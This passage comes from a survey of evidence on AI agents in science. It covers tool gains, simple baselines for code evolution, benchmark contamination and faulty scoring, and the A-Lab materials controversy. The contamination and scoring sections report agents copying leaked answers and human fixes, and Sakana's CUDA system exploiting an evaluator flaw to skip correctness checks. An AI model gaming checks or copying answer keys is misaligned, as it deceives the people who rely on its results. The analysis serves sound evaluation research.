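*PHREEQC-MCQ-200* is strong evidence against the idea that tools generally add little, which the results on images might suggest. Its 200 multiple-choice questions are about quantities that PHREEQC, the water-chemistry simulator mentioned above, can calculate. The table compares each model's score as an agent with the better of its two scores without the simulator, one from answering directly and one from reasoning first. The last two columns split the agent's accuracy by whether the model's direct answer was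 right.

| Model | Without simulator | With simulator | Tool gain (points) | Agent's accuracy where direct answer was right | Agent's accuracy where direct answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.0% | 83.5% | 41.5 | 83% | 84% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 43.0% | 84.0% | 41.0 | 86% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 35.0% | 72.5% | 37.5 | 65% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 34.5% | 54.0% | 19.5 | 56% | 53% |
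| GPT-5.1 | 39.0% | 54.0% | 15.0 | 59% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 40.5% | 23.5% | −17.0 | | |

All five gains are large. The last two columns also suggest that the lost answers, 10 to 32 per agent, are less worrying than they might appear. With four options per question, many of the models' correct direct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the agents had little knowledge to lose. If the models had known those answers, the agents should have done much better on those questions than on the rest, but they did about equally well on both.

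Gemini's loss came from the scaffold. PHREEQC can produce hundreds of thousands of characters of output, so in this version of the test the agent received only a table of contents and had to request the sections it wanted. Gemini often used up its 24 permitted steps before answering. When the scaffold returned the output directly, cut to 100,000 characters, Gemini scored 47.0%, 6.5 points above its better score without the simulator. The same change raised the simulator's benefit from 15.0 to 24.5 points for GPT-5.1 and from 19.5 to 27.0 for GPT-5.2, but made little difference to the three strongest agents. The measured effect of the simulator therefore depends on how the scaffold presents the output, especially for weaker models.

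Better models tend to gain less from tools on tests of knowledge and reasoning, because they already know more. Dang, Dao and Jiang (2026), in *Open, Reliable, and Collective*, gave agents OpenTools, a collection of 42 tools, and tested them on 15 benchmarks. GPT-4o mini rose from 42.2% without tools to 58.2% in a ReAct loop, while the stronger GPT-5 mini rose from 73.5% to 78.1%. The stronger model had less room to improve, but the tools also removed a smaller share of its errors, 17% compared with 28%. The quality of the tools also mattered, as an older collection of 13 tools added only 7.1 points for GPT-4o mini and 0.7 for GPT-5 mini. Dang and colleagues chose a suitable subset of tools for each benchmark, which may inflate all these gains.

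The pattern reversed on GAIA, whose tasks require actions outside the model. The 42 tools raised GPT-4o mini's score from 5.5% to 28.5% and GPT-5 mini's from 21.4% to 55.9%, so the stronger model gained more percentage points. A stronger model still needs to look things up for these tasks, and it can make better use of what it finds.

### How an evolutionary code search works

It is also hard to tell how much a scaffold contributed to a result. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in 2025, searches for better solutions by repeatedly rewriting computer programs. One of its tasks was to maximize the sum of the radii of 26 circles placed without overlaps in a square of side 1.

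A person first supplies a starting program, which outputs the position and radius of each circle, and an evaluator, which checks that the circles fit and adds up the radii. The scaffold selects some earlier programs from a database and puts them in a prompt, and a language model writes a new version. The evaluator runs the new version, and the scaffold stores it with its score. This cycle may repeat hundreds or thousands of times. The selection rule favours high scores but also variety, because a search that always builds on the current best program can get stuck. AlphaEvolve keeps several separate populations of programs for the same reason.

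According to Smith's (2026) summary in *The Little Scientist*, AlphaEvolve matched or beat the best known solution on about 75% of more than 50 mathematical problems and improved on it in about 20%. It also found the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's method for multiplying 4 × 4 complex matrices. The evaluator is an external checker, so the correctness of such results is seldom disputed, but their correctness does not show how much the elaborate selection of programs contributed to them.

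### Simple baselines with the same budget

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) tested this with two much simpler methods. Independent sampling asks the model for many programs, without showing it earlier ones, and keeps the best. Sequential sampling writes programs in batches, and the prompt for the next batch includes a random selection of those that ran, regardless of their scores. On the mathematical problems, the paper compared these methods with ShinkaEvolve, an open system similar to AlphaEvolve, because AlphaEvolve is not public. All the methods in that comparison used Gemini 2.5 models and the same prompts.

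| Task | Budget | Rival system | Independent sampling | Sequential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical problems from the AlphaEvolve paper | $20 per problem | ShinkaEvolve | matched or beat it on 4 | matched or beat it on 6 |
| 10 programming-contest problems | 50 programs each | ShinkaEvolve | beat it on 8 | beat it on 8 |
| 10 machine-learning competitions | 24 hours each | AIDE | matched or beat it on 2 | matched or beat it on 6 |

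In a fourth field, the systems designed scaffolds for answering questions from AIME, an American mathematics competition. When each winning design was evaluated ten times, the results of independent sampling and ShinkaEvolve were indistinguishable. Both had picked their winners from noisy tests of about 100 answers, so a lucky design could easily come first. Accuracy fell by more than 10 points on new questions. A simple majority vote over repeated answers did better than either system's design.

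Gideoni and colleagues report that at least one baseline matched or beat the elaborate system in every field. This summary gives the simple methods two chances to win, much as pooling two no-tool settings does. Independent sampling clearly lost in the machine-learning competitions. Each mathematical problem also had only one ShinkaEvolve run, because the runs were expensive. Even so, sequential sampling did well enough to show that ShinkaEvolve had no large advantage at these budgets.

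The evidence about AlphaEvolve itself is weaker. Sequential sampling matched or slightly beat AlphaEvolve's published results on four of the nine problems. In another problem, the goal is to have as many equal spheres as possible touch a central one in 11 dimensions. AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, and neither simple method got past 438. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert guidance, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of its search method, budget and guidance.

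Human choices about the problem often mattered more than the search. For one inequality, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and all three tested methods matched it. Gideoni and colleagues then restated the problem to let the programs search a wider class of functions. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. Hints in the prompt can matter too. ShinkaEvolve reached its published circle-packing result in three runs out of three with its usual expert advice, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. With so few runs this is weak evidence, but it is a reason to give competing systems the same prompt.

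A real discovery does not show that the search method was needed to make it. Gideoni and colleagues argue that papers such as AlphaEvolve's contribute both a set of discoveries and a method, and that the discoveries can make it seem unnecessary to compare the method with simple baselines. Skipping that comparison leaves untested whether the same model, evaluator and budget would have produced the discoveries without the method.

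### A scaffold taken apart

Smith's own project shows how this can happen. The Little Scientist is a scaffold that makes an agent follow the scientific method by requiring it to state a hypothesis, predict the score, write code, test it and explain any discrepancy. A second agent proposes a new approach when progress stalls. The system wrote a program for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that outperformed STREME, a standard tool, on 132 datasets. Its average accuracy score was 0.842, compared with 0.803 for STREME, and it ran 11 times faster. One could naturally have credited these gains to the scientific method.

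Smith then tested that explanation in a preregistered study, with the main comparisons fixed in advance. Smith ran ten versions of the scaffold, most of them missing one or more parts, ten times each, with 15 attempts per run. The control was the best of 15 programs that the same model wrote independently. All scores come from a small benchmark on which the agents could check their progress.

| Method | Average best score after 15 attempts |
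|---|---|
| Full scaffold | 0.794 |
| Hypotheses, predictions and explanations all removed | 0.846 |
| Best of 15 independent programs | 0.846 |
| Minimal prompt with only the task and the last attempt | 0.890 |

The full scaffold did worse than independent sampling and used seven to eight times as many tokens. The minimal prompt did best, but its lead largely disappeared on a separate set of 53 real datasets, where the best programs scored 0.877 (full scaffold), 0.876 (independent sampling) and 0.874 (minimal prompt). The agents had partly learned the quirks of the small benchmark. In one run, the score on the real data rose from 0.816 to 0.844 and then fell to 0.699 as the agent kept improving its score on the small benchmark.

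Smith had registered the prediction that no reduced version would beat the full scaffold, so the reversal is exploratory. Smith also added the minimal prompt later, and disclosed this. Ten runs per version are too few to rank the individual parts. The study covers only one task and one model, GLM-4.7, which is a narrow basis for Smith's conclusion that such agents only sample and recombine what they learned in training. It does show that a scaffold can produce a useful new program and still do worse than plain repetition with the same model.

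### Evidence for elaborate scaffolds

Other scaffolds have outperformed their rivals at equal cost. *AgentDiscover* (Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed rule for choosing earlier programs with a coding agent that directs the search. The agent can query a database of every previous attempt, write its own tools and run experiments before submitting a program. When it stalls, a new agent takes over with the same database but none of the earlier conversation.

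One task was to make a program run in as few processor cycles as possible, with all the systems using Claude Opus 5. AgentDiscover reached 1,016 cycles after spending $25 and eventually got down to 960. The best of four rival systems reached 1,098 after spending $118. On 11 other tasks, with the same model throughout and at most 100 submitted programs, AgentDiscover scored best on seven and tied for best on four.

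These results are good evidence that scaffolds differ, but weaker evidence about why. Every entry is a single run, and none of the rivals was plain repeated sampling. Letting an agent direct the search cannot be the whole explanation, because the rival CORAL also does this and finished the cycle-count task at 1,148, behind a more conventional evolutionary system. Farahbakhsh and colleagues credit the fresh starts and the database. They found that progress after a stall was more likely following a fresh start, but the agent often decided when to stop, so the comparison was not controlled.

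The researchers did run a controlled test of another component, an agent that reads earlier sessions and writes advice for the next one. They copied unfinished searches at 15 points and continued each with and without the advice, so both versions started from the same position. With advice, the next agent improved on the previous best within two attempts in 73% of cases, compared with 33% without. The advised search finished ahead in ten cases, behind in three and level in two. However, the adviser was Claude Opus 4.6 and the searching agent was the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so the advice added a stronger model and extra spending as well as a new component. A matched control would have spent the same amount on Opus in some simpler way.

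The evidence for fixed search rules is even weaker. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite a comparison of 30 such rules at equal budgets, in which none reliably beat a simple baseline across models and problems. Together, the studies suggest that elaborate rules for choosing which programs to show the model add little. Better handling of a long search may add more, but no one has yet compared AgentDiscover with the same coding agent working without the database at the same cost.

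### A rule for judging tool claims

In chemistry and more widely, tools help most when the task needs a computation or a fact that the model cannot supply itself. To apply this rule, a reader can ask whether the model could have produced what the tool returned. PHREEQC returns the result of a long numerical calculation, and a web search returns facts that the model may never have seen. Code that displays a picture the model can already read returns nothing new, and the gains on most image tests were correspondingly small.

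The same rule explains why simple search methods did so well. These methods omit the elaborate selection of earlier programs but still use the evaluator, which is itself a tool. In Smith's experiment, the average independent program scored 0.764 and the best of 15 scored 0.846, so choosing by the evaluator's score raised the result by about 0.08. The model could not have made that choice reliably without the evaluator. When agents had to predict the range of their next score, they were right only 32% to 61% of the time, depending on the version of the scaffold.

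How much a model can do without tools changes from one generation to the next, as the smaller average gain for GPT-5 mini suggests. A tool gain measured on an older model may therefore not hold for its successor, unless the task depends on information that no model contains, such as today's price or a new measurement.

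## Leaked answers and faulty scoring in tests of agents

A matched control can show that tools raised a score without showing that they helped the agent do the work. A search engine may lead the agent to a copy of the test with its answers, and the comparison would count this as a tool gain. Four faults can make a score too high:

- The model memorised the answers in training.
- The agent found the answers on the web during the test.
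- The test's designers left the answers in files that the agent could read.
- The scoring program accepted wrong work.

A model without tools can't search the web or open files, so only agents can find leaked answers during the test itself. Faulty scoring can affect any model, but an agent that runs code has more ways to exploit it, especially if it can see its score and try again. Each fault needs its own remedy. For example, keeping test questions out of the training data doesn't stop an agent from finding the answers online during the test. *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) therefore classifies contamination by the safeguard it defeats.

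### Answers found by searching

Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, studied this problem at Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers. They gave three of Perplexity's Sonar search agents the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPQA and SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The agents retrieved copies of these tests from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets, for about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam, 1% on SimpleQA and 2% to 4% on GPQA. In one run, an agent worked out an answer, found a different one in a copy of the test, and submitted that instead.

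The affected questions might be easier than the rest, so Han and colleagues ran them again with Hugging Face blocked. Accuracy on these questions fell by about 15 points. The rerun also showed an effect on GPQA for one agent, Sonar Deep Research, that did not show up in the comparison of affected and unaffected questions.

The 3% figure is a minimum, because the check covered only one website and relied on the test's name appearing in the page's address. The figure also depends on the search tool. Agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI almost never retrieved a Hugging Face page, perhaps because their tools could not read the site's previews.

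Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, looked for leaked answers across the whole web. They ran Tongyi Deep Research, an open agent from Alibaba, on six sets of medical questions, and had another model judge whether the retrieved text gave away the answer. That model flagged fewer than 1% of questions on MedXpertQA, a recent test, but 24% on MedMCQA, whose questions come from Indian medical entrance exams and circulate widely on revision sites.

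Wang and colleagues also counted searches that returned a page likely to be related to the test, whether or not it contained the answer. In four tests, the agent did better on questions with such searches than on the others, and in two it did worse. Counting suspicious web addresses is therefore a poor way to estimate how much a score is inflated.

### How much a leak can add

Suppose that a share *c* of the questions leaks. The agent answers these questions correctly at rate *a*, and would have answered them at rate *b* without the leak. Its results on the other questions stay the same, so:

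Rise in score = *c*(*a* − *b*)

For the Sonar agents on Humanity's Last Exam, *c* is 0.034 and *a* − *b* is about 0.15, which gives a rise of about 0.5 points. The table compares this with three results from Wang and colleagues.

| Agent and test | Questions leaked | Rise due to leakage | Total gain from search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonar Deep Research, Humanity's Last Exam | 3.4% | about 0.5 points | score roughly tripled |
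| Tongyi, 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam | 2.0% | at most 2.0 points | 9.4 points |
| Tongyi, MedMCQA | 24.3% | about 5.4 points | 14.9 points |
| Gemini Deep Research, 100 questions from MedQA | 60% | at most 3 points | 2 points |

The rise cannot exceed *c*, even if the agent copies every leaked answer and would otherwise have got them all wrong. The copies that Han and colleagues detected therefore cannot explain a tripled score. Anthropic's correction for Claude Opus 4.6, described above, was so small because of the same limit.

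A large leak can also have little effect on a score. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of the 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 97% with search turned off, so the leak could have raised its score by at most three percentage points.

*b* is hard to determine because measuring how an agent would have done on the leaked questions without the leak requires running them again. The MedMCQA estimate assumes that Tongyi would have answered 72.5% of them correctly, its average without search. Leakage could explain the whole 14.9-point gain only if that figure were about 34%, which seems unlikely because guessing among four options would already give 25%. Tongyi also correctly answered about 85% of the questions without a detected leak, so search probably helped on those too.

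The formula can also show that an estimate of leakage is too high. Wang and colleagues report inflation of up to 4% on their questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This appears to be the gap between Tongyi's overall score, 24.8%, and its score on the questions where no search returned a test-related page, 20.8%. But the detector found leaked answers for only three of the 149 questions, which can add no more than 2 points. The rest of the gap may be chance, since the lower score is based on 77 questions.

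Leakage can explain a large gain only if many questions leak and the agent would have failed most of them. Web access raised the score of xAI's Grok 4 on Humanity's Last Exam from 25.4% to 38.6%. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty and Grok copied every answer, about 18% of the test would have to leak to produce that gain. That is five times the rate found for the Sonar agents. Small leaks matter more in rankings. Han and colleagues note that only 2.2 points separated OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on the same exam.

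### When finding the answer is a real ability

Using search well is a real ability, and users want agents to look things up. This is a good reply to critics who treat every gain from search as suspect, but only when the agent finds and combines pages that would exist even if nobody had published the test. That skill will also work on users' new questions, while copying the test's answer key won't, because those questions don't have one.

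Han and colleagues came close to testing this distinction by restricting searches to pages dated before each test's release. On Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA, scores were lower than with unrestricted search but much higher than with no search. Much of the gain from search therefore seems to come from ordinary sources, although the date filter can miss pages that lack a date.

Some cases fall in between. Valyu Deep Research, a commercial agent, had no detected leaks on the MedQA questions but a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from research articles in the PubMed database. Finding the right article is what a doctor with the same question should do, and the article existed before the test. The result can therefore be a good measure of search ability, but it is a poor measure of whether the agent could interpret the evidence without the published conclusion.

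The reply also depends on what the test is supposed to measure. Han and colleagues argue that exams such as GPQA measure search poorly because they were designed to test knowledge and reasoning. They recommend tests built for browsing instead. But those tests would measure knowledge rather than search if the model already knew the answers and used the web only to confirm them, a possibility that *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) raises in its subtitle.

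### SWE-bench and the fixes left in the files

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether an agent can repair real software. Each problem comes from a reported bug in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The agent receives the report and the code from before the fix, and succeeds if its changes pass tests it cannot see. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 of these problems that software engineers checked in 2024.

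In 2025, outside researchers discovered that the copy of a project given to an agent could include later versions of the code, which contained the human fix. Some agents listed the project's history, found the fix and copied it. Consulting older versions is reasonable, but a developer making the same repair in practice would have no later versions to consult.

Nobody established how many results this flaw affected. Members of the SWE-bench team removed the later history and said the flaw had affected a tiny fraction of runs, mostly by recent models. But the people who reported it had searched past runs only quickly and had no automatic way to check the rest.

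In November 2025, SWE-bench (2025) introduced a check for submissions in which more than 20% of the repairs exactly match the human ones. One agent, Honeycomb, had a share of exact matches far higher than its success rate, which is odd because an exact copy of a human repair should pass. Its file contained 2,236 answers instead of 500, probably because someone had uploaded results for the full test by mistake. The check can catch word-for-word copying, but it will miss a copied repair if the agent changes a variable name.

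### Why OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified

Blocking access to later code does not stop a model from recalling repairs it saw in training. *The SWE-Bench Illusion* reports that leading models could name the file containing the bug up to 76% of the time from the bug report alone. This suggests memorisation but does not prove it, because models may know the layout of a famous project without having memorised a particular repair. *Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (2025) reports that models were six times better at locating the edited files on SWE-bench Verified than on other tests.

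OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) provides more direct evidence. OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test's problems for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the human-written fix or exact details of the problem for some tasks, and Claude Opus 4.5 reproduced a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that each model had seen some of the material, but not how many points this added to its score.

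OpenAI's other reason was that some tests reject correct work. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one problem, the tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the bug report. In another, the tests covered three bugs although the task described only one. The 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that o3 could not solve reliably.

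This flaw makes scores too low for models without leaked knowledge and rewards models that remember the original repair. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. In its reasoning on one of them, the model mentioned a parameter that the tests required but the task did not, and the software release that introduced it. If GPT-5.2 solved all 31 from memory, that would have added 6.2 points to its score.

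About 82 of the test's problems, or 16%, are flawed, so a model that failed all of them could score no more than about 84%. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* (2026) gives a later score of 96.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If that score covers all 500 problems, the model must have passed at least about 63 of the flawed ones. It had probably memorized the answers to many of these, although a strong model may also guess some unstated requirements.

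OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, and found fewer and milder signs of memorisation there. But agents can still look up the answers. Cursor, which sells a coding assistant, used a model to audit 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 on this newer test. The auditing model classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the known fix, either from the web or from the project's history. The agent might have solved many of those problems anyway, so the share of undeserved successes may be lower than 63%.

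Cursor reran the test with the project history removed and the web blocked except for software packages. It reports a growing gap between the normal and restricted scores. Removing all history may also remove legitimate clues about how the code works. Superconductor, another software company, deletes only the later history and keeps the earlier versions, which is closer to a developer's real situation.

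Passing the tests also does not mean that a project would accept the work. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, paid maintainers of these projects to review repairs by five models, with the original human repairs as a control. *The SWE-bench Reliability Crisis* reports that four maintainers reviewed 296 AI repairs that had passed the tests and would have rejected about half. It estimates that test scores overstate the share of repairs maintainers would accept by 24.2 points. Maintainers may reject working code because of its style, so a rejected repair did not necessarily fail to fix the problem.

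### The AI CUDA Engineer

A scoring flaw is especially dangerous when an agent searches for the highest score. In February 2025 the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system like those described above. It wrote CUDA kernels, small programs that run calculations on Nvidia's graphics chips. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports the company's claim that the kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the equivalent operations in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

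Outsiders tried to verify the speedups and could not. According to the newsletter Import AI (2025), one of them examined some of the kernels and found that the system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code. In a number of cases, this let a kernel avoid the correctness check. A program that skips the calculation can be extremely fast, and an evolutionary search keeps whatever scores best, so even a rare exploit can spread through later generations.

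Sakana admitted the problem within days. Its chief executive, David Ha, said that the system had "cheated" and that the real improvement was closer to 10% to 100% in preliminary results, according to a Nikkei Asia report relayed by Techmeme. The claimed speedup of 10 to 100 times is a gain of 900% to 9,900%, so the corrected gain is about 1% of the claimed one.

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) later rechecked Sakana's kernels in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* and found another weakness. KernelBench, the test behind the results, varied the values of a kernel's inputs but not their shape or arrangement in memory. Under broader testing, the share of correct kernels was 31 percentage points lower.

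Sakana's revised paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, introduces a stricter test and still reports kernels that outperform PyTorch in practical applications, but its abstract no longer mentions speedups of 10 to 100 times.

### Audits of agent tests

Zhu and colleagues examined Sakana's results as part of a wider audit. They wrote the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which sets requirements for sound tests of agents, and applied it to ten popular tests. In seven, an agent could pass without the intended ability or fail despite having it. Seven had scoring that did not reliably identify success, and all ten had shortcomings in how they reported results. The table lists some of the largest errors, including two in CVE-Bench, a security test that the team examined separately and repaired.

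| Test | Fault | Error in score |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-Lancer (paid software jobs) | Agents can overwrite the tests | up to +100 points |
| τ-bench (airline customer service) | An agent that does nothing passes the impossible tasks | up to +38 points |
| CVE-Bench (website security) | The scorer looks for an attack command without checking that it ran | +32.5 points |
| CVE-Bench (website security) | Agents can reach a restricted server by a shortcut | +10 points |
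| WebArena (website tasks) | Loose text matching and an unvalidated judge model | +1.4 to +5.2 points |
| OSWorld (Chrome tasks) | Websites changed after the test's release | −28 points |

Some of these figures do not measure errors in published scores. The 100 points for SWE-Lancer are what an agent could gain by cheating, but Zhu and colleagues do not report that any ranked agent did so. The 38 points for τ-bench are what an agent scores by returning empty answers, more than the 35% scored by an agent built on GPT-4o. A working agent would have solved some of the impossible tasks legitimately by refusing them, so its score may be inflated by much less.

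The OSWorld error lowered agents' scores rather than raising them. Changes to websites broke 13 of its 46 Chrome tasks, or 28%. An agent could lose the full 28 points on the Chrome tasks only if it would otherwise have solved every broken one, so this figure is best treated as an upper limit.

Smaller flaws can still change which agent appears best. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which incorrect repairs passed on 5.2% of SWE-bench Verified problems. By the formula above, this could raise a score by at most 5.2 points, yet the same line of work found that 24% of the top 50 leaderboard positions were wrong.

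The ten tests that Zhu and colleagues examined show that errors of 30 points can survive in widely used tests. They can't be used to estimate the size of the typical error, because Zhu and colleagues chose them for popularity and range and then looked for faults. Leaks and scoring faults can also compromise an agent's own research, and one agent-written study was withdrawn after a leak was discovered.

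## Materials discovery: A-Lab, GNoME and the identification of new compounds

Laboratory measurements are harder to game than scoring programs, but researchers still have to interpret them. On 29 November 2023, *Nature* published two papers on finding inorganic materials with AI. In one, Google DeepMind's GNoME predicted 2.2 million new crystals by calculation. The other reported that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory in California, had made 41 of the 58 new compounds it attempted in 17 days. Chemists who re-examined A-Lab's measurements concluded in 2024 that none of the compounds was new. In 2026 A-Lab's developers withdrew the claim of scientific novelty but stood by most of the syntheses.

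Specialised programs, rather than a general language model, make A-Lab's decisions, so it is not an agent in the strict sense used above. But an agent that runs a laboratory has the same problem of identifying what it has made.

### How GNoME predicts stable crystals

A compound tends to break up if a mixture of other compounds with the same elements in the same proportions has a lower energy. Chemists show this on a diagram called the convex hull, which connects the energies of the most stable compounds across all compositions. A compound on the hull is stable at absolute zero, but one slightly above it may still last indefinitely, as diamond does.

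Density functional theory (DFT), a standard approximation in quantum mechanics, can calculate these energies but is too slow for millions of candidates. According to *A Survey of AI for Materials Science* (2025), GNoME generates candidate crystals and estimates their energies with neural networks that treat a crystal as a web of linked atoms. It checks the promising ones with DFT and adds the results to the training data, so the estimates improve with each round.

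Descriptions of GNoME give two different totals, both of which count crystals predicted by calculation rather than materials made in a lab. The larger, 2.2 million, counts crystals more stable than mixtures of the compounds known beforehand. When the new crystals are also compared with one another, about 380,000 remain on the convex hull, meaning that no mixture of other compounds in the comparison is more stable. *Artificial Intelligence in Materials Science and Engineering* (2026) calls these highly stable.

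### How A-Lab chose and made its targets

A-Lab's developers took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of calculated compounds, and cross-checked them against DeepMind's data. As Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023) describe in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, they began with predicted compounds that had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD), the main catalogue of known crystals. They excluded radioactive, toxic and very rare elements, and any composition that appeared in a standard handbook or in a collection of syntheses extracted from published papers. That left 432 candidates, of which 146 were expected to survive in air. From these, they chose the compounds whose ingredients were easy to obtain.

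For each target, a program trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five recipes by analogy with similar materials. For one target, a magnesium nickel phosphate, the program found a recipe for a similar barium magnesium phosphate, kept two of the three ingredients and replaced barium carbonate with nickel oxide. Robots then weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground up the product and took an eight-minute X-ray scan.

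If the target made up half the product or less, a second program looked for a better route. The first recipes for CaFe₂P₂O₉, a calcium iron phosphate, stopped at two simpler phosphates that would release almost no energy by reacting further. The program tried other combinations of ingredients. One of them produced an intermediate that could release nearly ten times as much energy, and the yield of the target reached 75%.

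In the paper's current version, 30 of the 36 successes came from the literature-based recipes and six from the second program. Only 30% of the 353 recipes worked. The experiment had no matched control, such as recipes written by a chemist or recipes that always used the most common ingredients, so it cannot show how much the learned recipes helped.

### How powder diffraction identifies a compound

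A crystal reflects X-rays strongly only at certain angles, which depend on the spacing between its layers of atoms. A powder contains grains facing in every direction, so its reflections combine into a single graph of intensity against angle. The positions of the peaks give the spacings, and their heights depend on the types and positions of the atoms. Some information is lost, and different structures can produce the same graph.

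Chemists test a proposed structure against a measured diffraction pattern by Rietveld refinement. Software calculates the pattern that the structure would produce, then adjusts quantities such as the spacing between atoms and the share of each compound in the sample until the two patterns agree as closely as possible. Because the user has to supply the structure, a good fit shows that it is compatible with the data, but a different structure might fit just as well.

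In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues argue that anyone who claims a new compound must also test the alternatives: unreacted ingredients and every known compound that the ingredients could plausibly form. If known compounds explain the diffraction pattern, there is no reason to infer a new one.

A-Lab automated both steps. A neural network proposed which compounds were present, and a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, carried out the refinement. In the paper's supplement, Szymanski and colleagues report training the second program on eight patterns from a single compound, lithium manganese oxide, and testing it on three mixtures of two other compounds. This was narrow preparation for targets containing 33 elements. The program was also rewarded for reducing the overall mismatch between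 the two patterns. A small missing peak hardly affects that mismatch, but it can be enough to rule out a structure.

### Ordered and disordered crystals

Sodium chloride and potassium chloride have the same structure, a cubic grid in which metal and chloride ions alternate. The two salts can also form a single crystal in which the grid is regular but the composition is disordered, because sodium and potassium occupy the metal positions at random. Chemists call this a solid solution and write it Na₁₋ₓKₓCl, where *x* can be any fraction between 0 and 1.

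The mixed crystal's X-ray pattern looks like that of table salt with the peaks slightly shifted, because potassium ions are larger than sodium ions. The spacing between ions changes almost in proportion to *x* (Vegard's law), so researchers can work out the composition from the shift. If sodium and potassium instead took fixed positions in a repeating arrangement, the crystal would be ordered. Its repeating unit would contain more atoms, which usually adds peaks or changes their heights.

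Standard DFT needs a whole atom at every position, so databases such as the Materials Project contain only ordered crystals. Chemists may have known a disordered compound for decades while the database lists an ordered version of it as a new prediction. If a laboratory tries to make the ordered version and gets the disordered one, the X-ray diffraction patterns of the two can be so similar that software reports a success.

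Mg₃NiO₄ shows how to tell them apart. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide form a well-known solid solution with the same structure as table salt. The Materials Project predicted an ordered version, which should give an extra peak near 21 degrees, but Leeman and colleagues found no such peak in A-Lab's pattern. The edge of the repeating cube measures 4.2140 ångströms in magnesium oxide, 4.1718 in nickel oxide and 4.2031 in A-Lab's sample. By Vegard's law:

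Nickel share = (4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 0.26

The recipe called for 0.25. The sample therefore looks like an ordinary member of the known series.

X-ray diffraction can't always show whether A-Lab made the compound it reported. X-rays scatter from electrons, and tin has 50 electrons while antimony has 51, so swapping the two barely changes the diffraction pattern. One of A-Lab's reported successes was an ordered lead oxide containing both metals, which is therefore hard to distinguish by X-ray from the disordered form that chemists described in 1986. In another case, A-Lab's scans began at 10 degrees and missed the peak at 9.3 degrees that would have settled the identification.

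### The critique of March 2024

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised objections online soon after the A-Lab paper appeared. He then joined Leslie Schoop's group at Princeton for a full reanalysis, which became the paper by Leeman and colleagues. They examined 43 compounds, of which A-Lab's developers had classed 36 as successes and seven as partial successes, in which the target made up less than half of the sample. Two of the 36 had required human help, so the headline figure of 41 consisted of 34 successes and seven partial ones.

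The table shows the errors that Leeman and colleagues found among the 36. Some compounds have more than one.

| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The fit is too poor to support any conclusion | 18 |
| The structure fitted to the data is not the one predicted | 8 |
| A known disordered version exists, and nothing shows that the sample is ordered | 24 |
| The compound is correctly identified but already known | 3 |

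The third error affects two-thirds of the claimed successes. The second error often has the same cause, because A-Lab's developers sometimes substituted a disordered structure when the predicted ordered one did not fit. In most of these cases, the disordered compound was already in the ICSD.

A-Lab reported making Ba₂ZrSnO₆, but its fit to the diffraction data left several peaks unexplained. Leeman and colleagues accounted for all the obvious peaks with two known barium compounds and two of the unreacted ingredients.

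Leeman and colleagues accepted that A-Lab had made three of its 58 targets, or 5%. They counted none of the three as a discovery, because other researchers had already reported them between 2021 and 2023. Two of the three had poor fits, and Leeman and colleagues accepted these partly because the compounds were known to exist.

The critique by Leeman and colleagues also has limits. They traced the data from published graphs, which lowered its quality, and they do not present their own fits as definitive. For some compounds, such as Mg₃NiO₄, the missing peak is good evidence against the predicted crystal. For others, X-rays cannot distinguish the ordered version from the disordered one, and Leeman and colleagues prefer the known compound because it requires fewer assumptions. Neither side found an earlier report of CaNi(PO₃)₄, but its expected X-ray pattern is almost identical to that of a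 known nickel phosphate, so the measurement cannot show whether any calcium entered the crystal. The evidence therefore supports the conclusion that A-Lab had not demonstrated a new compound, but it does not rule out that A-Lab made one.

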